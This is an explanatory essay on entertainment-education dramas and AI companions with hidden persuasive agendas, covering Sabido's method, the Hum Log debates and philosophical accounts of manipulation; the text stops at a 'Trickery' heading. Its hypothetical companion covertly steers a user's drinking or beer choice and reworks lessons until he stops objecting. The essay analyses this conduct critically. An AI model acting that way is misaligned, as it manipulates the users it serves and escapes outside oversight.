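# When an Entertaining AI Companion Has an Agenda: Legitimate Influence and Covert Manipulation

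## What entertainment-education and AI companions are, and the question they raise

Entertainment-education is entertainment deliberately designed to change what its audience knows, believes or does. It is usually a radio or television soap opera whose plot teaches lessons about health, farming, literacy or family life. An AI companion is a chatbot with a lasting character that someone uses for a continuing relationship rather than for a single task. The two overlap when a companion entertains a person while trying to change what they know, believe or do. Broadcasters have done this publicly since the 1940s, but a companion does it in private, with one person at a time, on behalf of whoever sets its instructions. This raises the question of when such influence is legitimate and when it is covert manipulation.

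### From farming advice to the Mexican telenovela

The standard definition comes from Arvind Singhal and Everett Rogers, two communication scholars who followed the field from the mid-1980s. *The Entertainment-Education Strategy in Communication Campaigns* (Singhal and Rogers, 2001) defines entertainment-education as "purposely designing and implementing a media message to both entertain and educate", so as to raise knowledge, create favourable attitudes and change behaviour. "Purposely" is important because nearly every drama teaches its viewers something, but in entertainment-education somebody decides on the lesson beforehand. The amount of educational material varies enormously. In the late 1980s the Harvard Alcohol Project got a few lines about the designated driver, the friend who stays sober to drive the others home, into episodes of 75 American television programmes, while other projects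 run for thousands of episodes.

The best-known early case of entertainment-education is *The Archers*, a BBC radio serial about a farming family that grew out of food rationing. After the Second World War, the BBC wanted to help Britain's Ministry of Agriculture teach farmers more productive methods, but its dry talks by Ministry experts failed to attract farmers, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The Archers*. At a meeting in 1948, a farmer named Henry Burtt said farmers wanted "a farming Dick Barton", after the hero of a popular radio thriller. Everybody laughed, as The Open University's *Educating Archers* retells it, but the producer Godfrey Baseley took up the idea. The serial began in 1951 with Ministry material in its first episode. It is still on air, though RadioToday's *The Archers turns 75 with Radio 4 celebrations* notes that its stories now follow changing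 social issues. Australia had an earlier example in *The Lawsons*, a 1944 radio serial that spread new farming methods, according to Singhal and Rogers (2004) in *The Status of Entertainment-Education Worldwide*.

The same thing happened by accident on television, in what became the field's founding example. In 1969 a Peruvian channel began showing *Simplemente María*, a telenovela (a Latin American television soap opera) about a migrant from the Andes who works as a maid, takes evening literacy classes, learns to sew and ends up running a fashion empire. According to Singhal (2007), in *Popular Media and Social Change*, its producers wanted only to make a profitable show. Housemaids in several countries took up sewing, and enrolment in sewing and literacy classes rose. María used a Singer sewing machine, and Singer's sales climbed in each Spanish-speaking country that showed the serial.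 About 10,000 people turned up in Lima for the filming of María's wedding, many of them in their best clothes and carrying gifts for the couple. Singer bought advertising during the broadcasts and gave the lead actress a small gold sewing machine.

Miguel Sabido, a writer, director and producer at the Mexican network Televisa, saw the same jumps in Mexico and analysed the serial to find out what had produced them. Between 1975 and 1982 he made seven telenovelas to do deliberately what *Simplemente María* had done by luck. In his 2021 account, Sabido says his premise was that entertainment could be used "to achieve a proven social benefit without losing the audience". *Ven Conmigo* (Come with Me) promoted adult literacy classes. Singhal puts enrolments during its run at 839,943, while Sabido says more than half a million and dates the serial a year earlier. It is harder to establish how many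 of those enrolments the drama caused.

### How a Sabido drama works

The writers start from a values grid, a written list of the behaviours that the drama will encourage and discourage. They derive the characters from this list, as The Communication Initiative's *Sabido Methodology* describes. Positive characters already practise the behaviour the drama promotes, and negative characters reject it. Transitional characters start out ambivalent and change as the story goes on. In Igartua's (2025) example of a drama about racism, the negative character voices openly racist views and the positive character speaks up for immigrants in conversation. A transitional character might start with views close to the negative character's and end with views close to the positive character's.

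The plot then gives each character's actions visible consequences. In *Acompáñame* (Accompany Me), Sabido's serial about family planning, the likeable heroine Martha visits a clinic and things go well for her. In *Ven Conmigo*, a character who refuses to join a literacy class suffers for it. Sabido took the principle from Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist who had shown in the early 1960s that children who watched a film of an adult beating a plastic doll later beat one themselves. Sabido reasoned that if people learn aggression from figures on a screen, they can also learn to enrol in a class.

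Serials can also run for years, which lets audiences form bonds with the characters and learn from the consequences of their choices, according to Population Media Center, an American non-profit that makes them. A long run also gives the wavering character time to fail a few times before changing, which is closer to how people change in life. The same organisation describes the social content as woven in "unobtrusively yet obviously", two aims that are in tension.

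Viewers do not always take the lesson a programme's makers intended. Singhal and Rogers describe an "Archie Bunker effect", named after the bigot in the American comedy *All in the Family*. Highly prejudiced viewers were more likely than others to watch the programme and to see Archie as lovable and honest. Some women who watched the Indian serial *Hum Log* took Bhagwanti as a role model, though its makers had intended her as a warning. Singhal and Rogers think this usually affects only a very small part of an audience, but the writers can do nothing about it once an episode has aired.

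The people who brought presents to María's wedding had a parasocial relationship with her, a lasting one-sided bond with a media figure who does not know the viewer. The psychologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described such bonds in 1956 and wrote of "intimacy at a distance", a phrase quoted in the International Society for Presence Research's *Our fictional friends*. Schramm explains in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* that the bond is one-sided because the character's actions can reach the viewer but the viewer's reaction cannot reach the character, though some viewers talk to the set anyway. Sabido knew about these attachments and wrote his telenovelas to encourage them, because people learn more readily from someone they care about.

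### AI companions and who uses them

Researchers and lawmakers both define AI companions by what the system can do, regardless of its maker's intent. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that covers any robot or conversational agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users". The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, now law, applies to systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service and similar business purposes.

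Most people who use AI as a companion do not use a specialist product. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University in the United States, found that 83% of the people it classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months. Only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around invented characters.

Estimates of how many people have an AI companion depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 4% of American adults said they ever use chatbots for companionship, 10% for emotional support or advice and 25% for fun or entertainment. In May, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% had tried a companion app at least once but only 8% called themselves frequent users. Elon's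 figure of 27% of adult internet users is that high because it counts anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, ranging from romantic chat to amusement.

Younger people report more companion use. In a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The best recent figure for American children, 65% of 9- to 17-year-olds, is less helpful because it counts ordinary chatbots as well as companions (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*).

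Regular companionship with an AI still seems to be a minority habit among American adults, at around 4 to 8%, while a much larger group occasionally uses a chatbot to discuss a personal problem or pass the time. The larger group is relevant here too, because a chatbot can also teach something to people who came for entertainment. Among Elon's companion users, 31% consider their chatbot a friend and 39% have told it things they would not tell other people, but only 31% have a lot of trust, or complete trust, in the privacy of those conversations.

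### What changes when the storyteller is a companion

Everyone who tunes in to a broadcast gets the same episode. In 1996, 184 people in the Indian village of Lutsaan signed or thumbprinted a letter against dowry after following a radio serial whose heroine killed herself over it. They could act together because they had all heard the same story. A bishop or a newspaper critic could also have heard it and objected. Some serials even make their lesson explicit. Each episode of *Jasoos Vijay*, an Indian detective series about HIV, ended with the film actor Om Puri drawing viewers' attention to its central dilemma. An AI companion, by contrast, tells its story to one person, and two users who compare notes may find that they heard different stories. Only the operator, meaning the company, charity, government or other body that deploys the chatbot and sets its instructions, is well placed to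 see the whole pattern.

Broadcasters adapt to their audiences, but slowly and for the whole audience at once. The makers of *Bienvenida Salud*, a radio programme in the Peruvian Amazon, drew the theme of each episode from listeners' letters. In 2004, Singhal and Rogers expected that the internet would allow "tailoring", the fitting of a message to an individual. An AI companion can do this from one sentence to the next, and equally well for a good aim or a bad one. If a listener starts to admire the wrong character, the system can rewrite that character by the following evening, which a soap opera writer could not do.

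An AI companion can use what users tell it to tailor what it says to them. People tend to disclose a great deal to conversational agents, including sensitive matters they would keep from other people, according to Hwang and colleagues. The writers of *The Archers* knew about farmers in general, whereas a companion with a memory can remember that one particular man drinks after phone calls with his brother.

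Companions also "talk back", as Hwang and colleagues put it, which strains the idea of a parasocial relationship because the user's reaction now reaches the character and shapes what it says next. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on Character.AI, suggests that the resulting illusion of reciprocity could make these bonds stronger than bonds with characters who cannot reply. Its argument is tentative and calls for more research, though some users reported missing real-life engagements to spend more time on the site. Talking back may also favour the user, who can ask a companion at any moment whether it is trying to sell something, as no viewer could ask María about sewing machines. Whether the companion answers honestly depends largely on how the operator has set it up.

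### Sam and the evening serial

An invented case will help make these differences clearer. Sam lives alone and drinks a few beers most evenings. A very funny AI companion on his phone tells him a serial about a failing seaside hotel. Dot, the night porter, gave up drink years ago and swims at dawn. Ray, the owner, is charming and usually drunk, and keeps losing the guests' deposits. Col, the cook, might turn out like either of them. One night Sam mentions that he sleeps badly after a third beer. In the next night's episode, Col is lying awake at four in the morning.

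This is a Sabido drama for one listener. Sam knows throughout that he is talking to a machine, so he has had AI disclosure. The origin of the aim varies, as does whether he has had agenda disclosure, which means being told what the machine is trying to change in him and for whom.

| Version | Who chose the aim | Where the story steers Sam | What Sam knows about the aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
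| A | Sam, who asked for help in cutting down | Toward drinking less | All of it, though not which scenes will carry the lesson |
| B | A health charity, which pays for the companion | Toward drinking less | The charity has told him |
| C | The same charity | Toward drinking less | Nothing |
| D | A drinks company | Toward its own brand of beer | Nothing |

In versions B, C and D, the companion has an embedded agenda, meaning an aim to change the user's beliefs or behaviour that is built into a conversation the user came to for another reason. Sam's reason was the hotel. Version A hardly fits this definition, because Sam came partly for the change. All four versions differ from overt persuasion, in which the attempt to persuade is evidently the subject of the conversation. For example, Sam might ask whether he drinks too much, and the chatbot might argue that he does.

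B and C can be identical except for the charity's statement. C and D involve the same secrecy but differ in their aim and in who benefits. D also resembles what happened with Singer, except that Singer's gain was unplanned and viewers could see the machine on screen.

### Reading an effect in standard deviations

Whether any version would work on Sam is a question of measurement, and studies in this area measure very different things, from enrolments to answers on an attitude scale. To compare them, researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD). The SD describes how widely people's scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the middle. The size of an effect is then

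effect = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ SD

Suppose people like Sam average 10 drinks a week, with a standard deviation (SD) of 5. If a companion lowers the average to 9, the effect is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2 SD. On a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a person from the middle of the group to a point where about 42% of the others drink less. An effect of 0.5 SD, or two and a half drinks, moves the same person to about 31%, and one of 0.8 SD to about 21%. Psychologists commonly call these effects small, medium and large, but the labels are rough, and a small effect on millions of listeners can outweigh a large one on a few hundred.

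The size of the unit also depends on the group. The same one-drink drop counts as 0.4 SD among people whose drinking varies half as much. And an average doesn't show who changed. A fall from 10 drinks to 9 could mean that everyone had one fewer, or that one person in ten stopped drinking while Sam and the rest drank as much as before.

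## The ethical debate among makers of educational drama

Sabido's method raised ethical concerns almost as soon as he showed it abroad. In September 1981 he presented clips from *Acompáñame* to about 80 media officials in Strasbourg. *Hum Log Story* (Singhal and Rogers, 1991) reports that most of the discussion was favourable, but some officials thought the method might be too powerful and asked what would happen if a "Hitler-like political leader" used it.

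Arvind Singhal and a fellow communication scholar, William Brown, did most to turn such worries into a list. They were also promoting the method, so this is largely a debate among friends of educational drama. They described four ethical dilemmas in 1990 and seven by 1997. In their usage a "prosocial" message is one that shows thoughts, feelings or behaviour that most members of a society consider desirable. Hart (2009) quotes the full list in *What are the ethical issues of promoting prosocial messages in popular media?*

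| Dilemma | What it asks | On the 1990 list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosocial development | Is it right to use the media to steer a society's development? | Yes |
| Prosocial content | How can producers tell prosocial content from antisocial content? | Yes |
| Source-centred | Who should decide what is prosocial for other people? | No |
| Audience segmentation | Who should receive the message, and who misses out? | No |
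| Oblique persuasion | What justifies "sugar coating" a lesson with entertainment? | No |
| Sociocultural equality | Does the drama treat all social and cultural groups as equally important? | Yes |
| Unintended effects | What should producers do about lessons they never meant to teach? | Yes |

Some of these are ordinary problems of public communication. A family planning drama for married couples may leave out single teenagers who need the same advice. Researchers who want a comparison group have to withhold a programme from some people, as they did for two years in one region of Tanzania. Sugar-coating is more specific to entertainment-education, and it was added to the list late. Brown and Singhal raised five ethical questions in *Ethical Considerations of Promoting Prosocial Messages Through the Popular Media*, a few years after the first four, and sugar-coating was still not among them.

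### Sugar-coated lessons

Singhal and Rogers say educational drama takes a "somewhat oblique route" to persuasion. It coats the lesson with entertainment partly to break down people's "learning defenses". Audiences may think a programme is only entertaining them when it is also teaching them.

How troubling this is depends on whether the entertainment overcomes a viewer's boredom or her disagreement. Many government programmes about farming or health are so dull that people switch them off, and a viewer loses nothing when better jokes keep her watching. Disagreement is different. If a health official tells her to have fewer children, she can think of reasons not to, but if a likeable character has two children and prospers, she may never consider her objections because nobody has presented an argument to her. Those objections are part of how she makes up her own mind, so bypassing them needs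 much more justification than overcoming her boredom.

The makers' practical advice does not separate the two. In *Educating Through Television*, Singhal and Rogers (1989) warn that audiences will reject educational content that is "too blatant or hard-sell". *Hum Log*, an Indian television serial about a lower-middle-class family, had this problem early in its run of 156 episodes in 1984 and 1985. According to Singhal and Rogers (1991), the first episodes got disappointing ratings, and viewers complained about the sermons on family planning, the slow plot and the acting. After 13 episodes the makers diluted the family planning theme, gave more room to women's status and family harmony, and added a story about gangsters and political corruption. Ratings then rose rapidly, reaching as high as 90% in the Hindi-speaking north.

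It is hard to tell from this whether viewers were bored or disagreed. But they noticed the lesson, so they could complain about it and get it changed.

*Hum Log* also stated its lessons more openly than the advice about blatancy would suggest. At the end of every episode, Ashok Kumar, a much-loved film actor, spent about a minute summing up the events and telling viewers what they might do about them in their own lives. Singhal and Rogers count these epilogues among the reasons for the serial's success. Apparently, an audience that enjoys a story will accept being told its purpose, which counts against the idea that a lesson has to stay hidden to be watchable. But this is one serial with a very popular presenter, on a national network that had no competitor, and other audiences may be less patient.

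### Three replies from the defenders

The defenders' broadest reply is that no entertainment is value-free. Brown and Singhal argue that removing every film and programme with persuasive influence would leave little to watch. They cite a study of American daytime soap operas in which most of the sexual relationships were between people not married to each other, yet almost nobody became pregnant or caught a disease. Viewers were learning about sex from these programmes, whether or not anyone had planned it.

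This is a good answer to the claim that television was neutral before educators used it, but a weaker one to an objection to deliberate steering. A soap opera that shows affairs without consequences may well influence people, but its producers do not measure the effect on viewers' behavior and adjust the plot to increase it. The reply also justifies too much. In the invented case of Sam and his evening serial, the drinks company could correctly point out that any story set in a hotel conveys some attitude to beer, and if that excuses the charity's hidden aim, it also excuses the company's.

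Singhal and Rogers add that other people who try to change behaviour rarely ask such questions. Agricultural advisers seldom worry about the ethics of introducing a new breed of rice, or health workers about promoting vaccination. That is probably true, and the dramatists deserve credit for worrying. But a farmer who accepts the new rice knows what the adviser is promoting, while the audience of a drama may not know that it is meant to change their behaviour.

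Their answer to the sugar-coating problem is that most audiences realise the programmes are both educational and entertaining. *Hum Log* offers some support. According to The Communication Initiative, 94% of survey respondents found it entertaining, 83% found it educational and 91% said it addressed social problems. But Ashok Kumar explained the point of each episode to viewers, which made the educational aim hard to miss. The figures are therefore better evidence for open labelling than for the claim that audiences recognise the educational aim of unlabelled dramas.

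Viewers who know that a serial is educational also don't necessarily know the agenda behind it. A viewer in Delhi could easily have called *Hum Log* educational without knowing that a population organisation in New York had spent years promoting the idea to her government.

This reply is in some tension with the reason for the coating. If nearly everyone sees the lesson, the coating hides little, and the drama must get past people's defences in some other way, perhaps because they like the characters. Brown and Cody found that viewers who were more aware of the prosocial content of *Hum Log* believed more strongly in family planning and in women's freedom of choice. This suggests that noticing a lesson need not make people reject it. It does not show that openness persuades, because people who already favoured women's freedom may have been quicker to notice the theme.

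The last of the three replies is that the aims are widely shared. Singhal and Rogers ask, "Who would want individuals to contract HIV/AIDS?" But people who all want to prevent HIV can disagree sharply about how to do it. Brown and Singhal describe American parents and school officials who feared that films about condoms would make teenagers think adults approved of promiscuity. People did not share even an aim on abortion. When the heroine of the comedy *Maude* chose an abortion in 1972, some viewers found the episode prosocial and others highly offensive. Supporters of abortion rights complained about a 1985 episode of the police drama *Cagney and Lacey* that showed a group picketing an abortion clinic.

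Brown and Singhal's examples show how broadly the term "prosocial entertainment" can be applied. One is a film that taught Bangladeshi parents how to treat a dehydrated baby. Another is *Superbook*, an animated series of Old Testament stories from an American religious broadcaster, which drew large audiences in Albania, until recently an officially atheist state. Almost any parent would accept the film as a public service, but many would regard the series as missionary work, which is different even if it is legitimate.

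The definition of "prosocial" makes this worse. If it means whatever most people already consider desirable, a drama promoting women's equality would count as antisocial in any country where most people oppose equality, which is where its makers would most want to show it. Requiring everyone's agreement would be no better. Hart observes that the Ku Klux Klan could then make a programme against racism unethical by objecting to it. The makers needed a standard that did not depend on current opinion, so they looked for one in law.

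### Who signs the values grid

Before production starts, the makers draw up what they call a moral framework. They look for principles in the country's constitution, its statutes or an international document it has signed, such as the United Nations' declaration of human rights. They derive the values grid from these principles. In an example from Singhal and Rogers, a constitution might promise all citizens "an equal opportunity for personal and professional development". The grid would turn this into two statements, that it is good to send a girl to school and that it is bad not to.

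Government, religious and media officials sign the grid, and sometimes commercial sponsors do too. Sabido asked leaders of the Catholic Church in Mexico to help write the grid for his family planning serial. This was shrewd, because the Church could have done the serial more damage than anyone else.

The procedure mainly protects the production. A bishop who has signed the grid will find it awkward to denounce the programme later, and writers can cite the grid when a sponsor or minister pressures them. Audiences benefit indirectly, because the makers have to write down their aims and show them to people with different interests, any of whom can refuse to sign. A drinks company that wanted Sam to switch to its own beer would struggle to derive that aim from a constitutional principle or to get a health minister to sign it.

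But the audience does not sign the grid, and the people who do may not speak for it. Where one party controls the ministry, the broadcaster and the clergy, all three signatures represent that party's approval. The safeguard therefore does not answer the Strasbourg worry about a dictator, since dictatorships also have constitutions and officials. Officials can also reject too much. *Oshin*, a Japanese serial about a poor young woman who succeeds through hard work, was very popular in Iran after the revolution. According to Brown and Singhal, Ayatollah Khomeini suspended it on learning that Iranian women were naming their children after the heroine and calling her a model for women's emancipation. A grid that needed his signature would have kept those viewers from seeing a story they wanted.

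Rights also differ in how directly they support a recommended behaviour. Equal opportunity fairly directly supports sending girls to school. Advising a particular couple to stop at two children is harder to derive from any general right, and the people who draft the grid make that judgement for everyone else.

And the grid addresses a drama's aim but not its secrecy. In version C of Sam's serial, where the charity says nothing, a health minister and an archbishop could both have signed a grid in favour of drinking less, and Sam still wouldn't know the serial had that aim.

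The makers also hear from the audience by researching people's needs before production, employing local writers and reading letters. *Hum Log* received about 400,000 letters. In one storyline a police inspector, Samdar, lost his sight in an explosion while trying to save a child, and the epilogue asked viewers to sign eye donation cards. Three viewers wrote jointly to the scriptwriter, Manohar Shyam Joshi, begging him to "have mercy on Samdar", and Joshi gave the inspector his sight back. These viewers had real influence, but over the plot rather than the show's aims, and only after the audience had started watching.

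### Deciding what is good for other people

Critics of entertainment-education object that outsiders with money decide what is good for people who have little say. They have called the programmes one-way and non-participatory. *The Entertainment-Education Communication Strategy* (Singhal and Brown, 1996) concedes that the central ethical problem is who decides what is good. *Entertainment-Education Media Strategies for Social Change* (Brown and Singhal, 1999) connects the method's weaknesses with an older, hierarchical idea of development. Western nations promoted centralised mass media campaigns in poor countries from the 1950s to the 1970s, and scholars who pointed to the widespread failure of those campaigns wanted local people to help design them.

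Critics can find much to object to in the origins of *Hum Log*. David Poindexter, who ran Population Communications International in New York, had been looking for a way to promote family planning through the mass media when he met Sabido in 1977. In December 1981 he showed a video of *Acompáñame* to about 20 Indian media and health officials over dinner in New Delhi, on a cassette player that the United States Information Agency had supplied. He left thinking he had failed. In 1982 he returned for a workshop and arranged for an Indian official to visit Mexico. In 1983 he and Sabido met the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who was enthusiastic. Later that year, the senior civil servant at India's broadcasting ministry put the idea to 25 writers, producers and directors, and went ahead with it even though most of them disliked it.

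Singhal and Rogers conclude that transferring the method usually takes years of personal contact between an outside organisation and national leaders. The effort to persuade thus began with national leaders, and no one asked the future audience. The head of the same organisation also attended the meeting with the head of All India Radio where, according to The Communication Initiative, the idea for the later radio serial *Tinka Tinka Sukh* (Happiness Lies in Small Things) arose.

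The later history of *Hum Log* is less favourable to the critics. An Indian novelist wrote the serial, and when viewers objected to the sermons, the makers toned down the family planning theme, which had brought Poindexter to India. Outside funders can start a serial without being able to keep it to their purpose, at least when the audience is free to switch off.

Funding can also come from several sources. Soul City, a South African organisation that makes health dramas, got roughly equal shares of its money from the government, international donors, companies and broadcasters, according to Singhal and Rogers. It also owned what it commissioned and could veto work that fell below its standards, so no funder could easily dictate the story. Participation went further in India's Kheda district, where villagers helped to design television serials and acted in them.

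Brown and Singhal propose that programmes that cross cultures are ethical when viewers regard their influence as beneficial to their communities. But successful persuasion changes what people regard as beneficial. If the hotel serial turns Sam into a contented non-drinker, he will probably approve of it. If the drinks company makes him loyal to its brand instead, he might approve of the company just as warmly. Approval given afterwards has some value, particularly from people who have learned who was behind the programme, but it is a poor substitute for asking viewers first.

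### Archie Bunker and the 80% figure

All these safeguards assume that audiences will learn roughly the lesson on the grid. Archie Bunker, the bigot in *All in the Family*, is the standard counterexample. Brown and Singhal claim that already prejudiced viewers became more firmly prejudiced because they identified with him, but the research they cite can't establish that. For their 1974 study, the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach surveyed people who already watched the programme. Such a survey can show that bigots liked Archie, but not that he made them more prejudiced.

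The other famous case is Bhagwanti, the self-sacrificing mother in *Hum Log*, whose husband and mother-in-law treat her badly. The makers intended her suffering as an argument for equality. Brown and Singhal report that 80% of the women who watched chose her as a positive role model, and India Together repeats the figure as fact. If the figure is right, the serial's central warning failed with most of its female viewers.

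The 80% figure deserves caution. Brown and Singhal credit it to a 1989 book chapter by Singhal and Rogers. *Pro-Social Observational Learning from Television Soap Opera Models* (Singhal, 1988) had reported the underlying audience research a year earlier. It describes a survey of 1,170 adults in and around Delhi, Pune and Madras, who were asked whether they had learned prosocial behaviour from each of the ten main characters. At most, little more than half said they had learned it from Bhagwanti.

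That neither refutes nor supports the 80%. The survey asked a different question and included men, and a woman could have answered yes either because Bhagwanti's misery had taught her to stand up for herself or because she admired Bhagwanti's patience. Singhal also acknowledges that the survey, which took place about 18 months after the last episode, could not measure exactly what people had learned. Four women in five would also be far more than the small minority that Singhal and Rogers expect to misread a character. In their example, 1% of male listeners in Tanzania took a promiscuous truck driver as a positive model.

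Many men admired Bhagwanti and wrote in to say that India needed more women like her. The script may partly explain this. Brown and Cody found that the serial's female role models did not consistently promote women's status, because their behaviour sometimes had bad consequences for them. Viewers who saw an assertive daughter suffer and a patient mother win sympathy had some reason to prefer patience.

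Unintended readings count against the claim that these dramas reliably do good, but they also give some reason to doubt that the dramas are manipulative. Defenders say that drama lets people draw their own conclusions, and the men who wrote in praise of Bhagwanti had evidently done so.

### Anti-drug storylines for credit

In January 2000 the journalist Daniel Forbes reported in the online magazine *Salon* that the White House drug policy office had been giving American television networks financial credit for anti-drug storylines. Congress had funded a large anti-drug advertising campaign on the condition that broadcasters donate airtime to match what the government bought. Networks could meet part of that obligation with suitable episodes of their ordinary programmes, which left them more airtime to sell to other advertisers. The office or its contractors looked at scripts, sometimes before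 broadcast, and nobody told viewers about the arrangement.

This scheme met the defenders' criteria fairly well. Few people want teenagers to take drugs, and an elected legislature had paid for the campaign, which is about as strong an endorsement as a values grid can have. The networks' dramas had always carried values. But viewers had no way of knowing that a network had a financial reason to give a story a particular ending. That was enough to cause a scandal, so the appeal to shared aims evidently did not settle the matter for the public.

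The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, considered a complaint from a group that campaigned to reform marijuana laws. American law requires broadcasters to identify the sponsor when they receive money or anything else of value for airing material. In December 2000 the commission's enforcement staff concluded that the networks should have identified the drug policy office as a sponsor, but did not fine them. Under the decision, government agencies could still support storylines as long as the audience could find out about the support. Whether the audience can find out is also close to the difference between versions B and C of Sam's serial.

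### What would survive in a private companion

An operator could keep most of the formal procedures used in educational drama. A charity with a companion like Sam's could derive its aims from a public document, write a values grid, have doctors and patient groups sign it, and take money from several funders. It could even end each episode with a one-minute epilogue, like Ashok Kumar's, to explain the story's purpose to Sam.

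It could also ask each user to agree to its aims, which a broadcaster cannot do with fifty million soap opera viewers. Sam could read the grid, strike out the line about swimming at dawn and agree to the rest. Experiments on disclosure could test how well people understand such an agreement and whether it changes the effect of the story.

Experts could review only part of what a companion says. They can read the script of a drama episode before it airs, but a companion composes its lines as it talks. Reviewers can therefore check its instructions and a sample of its conversations, but not the story that Sam will hear tonight. There would also be no scriptwriter who might refuse to write something or might tell a journalist about it.

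The bigger loss is that outsiders can see less of what an AI companion says. Forbes was investigating programmes that millions had watched, and anyone could compare them with what the government wanted. Unless the companion's operator opens its records, an outsider would have little more than Sam's recollection of a funny story about a hotel.

Sam would also lose a protection that *Hum Log*'s viewers had. When they complained about sermons, the makers had to cut some of the preaching, because they had one serial to offer everyone. A companion that detects Sam's irritation can keep the same aim and make the lesson harder to spot, trying one version after another until he stops objecting.

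## What philosophers mean by manipulation

Most people would find a companion manipulative if it rewrote its lesson every evening until Sam stopped objecting, but it is hard to say exactly why. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry (2018, revised March 2026), starts from ten everyday tactics, including charm, nagging, guilt trips, peer pressure and exaggeration. People call all of these manipulation, yet a nagging child and a smooth liar do not seem to be doing the same thing.

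Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, as when a robber points a gun. Plenty of influence is neither, including some that hardly anyone would call manipulative, such as dressing up for a job interview. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as difficult to separate from legitimate influence, and philosophers draw the line in several places.

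### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an especially influential account in *Online Manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions. The manipulator usually exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as a common bias or a moment of insecurity. On their account, intentionally hidden influence counts as manipulation even if it exploits no weakness, but they think people should worry more when it targets one person's particular weaknesses.

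Susser and colleagues explain the idea with two stories about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade the finest martinis in front of her. She can see what they are doing and take it into account, so they have not manipulated her, even if she gives in. In the second, other friends know she worries about her weight, and they secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She decides not to drink, which she herself thinks is the better choice. Susser and colleagues say these friends did manipulate her, because they influenced her decision without her knowledge. This is very close to version C of Sam's serial, in which the charity hides its aim.

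The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that hiddenness is hard to define. If a government prints gruesome photographs on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can tell roughly why the pictures are there. They consider an influence hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Their example is a government that prints the warnings because the alcohol lobby has bribed officials to drive smokers towards drink. By this standard, the charity in version B must tell Sam that it wants him to drink less, though it need not tell him which scenes are likely to work on him.

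Guilt trips are the best-known counterexample. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a woman, Janice, who has booked a holiday in New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels. He hides nothing, but most people would say he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues reply that if Janice could not resist, her father coerced her, and if she could, he persuaded her with bad reasons. This preserves their definition, but it puts an anxious father in the same category as either an armed robber or someone making an argument. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, settle for covertness as a useful proxy that fails in cases like this one.

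Michael Klenk raises a further objection in *(Online) Manipulation*. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, this appeal doesn't count as manipulation, even though the salesman behaved exactly as he would have with a more gullible customer. Klenk also fears that this view would lead governments to educate the victims and leave the manipulators alone. Susser and colleagues have a fair answer, since they mostly discuss "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman used such a strategy even though it failed. The guilt trip is still a problem for their view.

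### Bypassing reason or damaging it

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason altogether, as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would if it worked as people imagine. Very little influence works this way. None of Noggle's ten tactics does, and neither does the hotel serial, since Sam thinks about Dot and Ray a good deal.

Some philosophers therefore broaden the idea of manipulation to include any influence that is not rational. This is too broad, because frightening films about texting while driving, appeals to imagine yourself in somebody else's place, and every drama that moves its audience would all count as manipulation.

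A more promising version holds that manipulators use a person's reasoning and damage it. Massimo Renzo argued in 2025 that they deliberately interfere with someone's efforts to respond to their own reasons. The victim then does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If Sam cuts down only because Dot is glamorous, when his own reason to cut down is his sleep, the charity may have manipulated him into a sensible choice. But "reasons" can mean several things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, including what would be good for Sam and what Sam believes would be good for him.

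Sunstein (2016) defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's "capacity for reflection and deliberation". Treating manipulation as a matter of degree suits stories quite well, because dramas differ widely in how much they give their audience to think about. The word "sufficiently" causes a problem, however. Sunstein thinks it could be right to manipulate a kidnapper in order to save the victim. Susser and colleagues reply that if it is right, the kidnapper presumably got as much chance to reflect as he was owed, so by Sunstein's definition nobody manipulated him.

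In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein offers two quite different accounts of manipulation and doubts that any single definition will cover every case. He also separates what the word means from whether the act is wrong, so a manipulative act might be a good one, such as when a doctor manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), he explains that he would have the law start with the worst practices, because a general ban would risk being both vague and too broad.

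Even if no entertainment is value-free, as the dramatists say in their defence, that does not entitle an operator to set out to give Sam a particular attitude to beer. People defend nudges, which are small changes in how a choice looks, in a similar way. They say a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train who is travelling to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

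### Trickery

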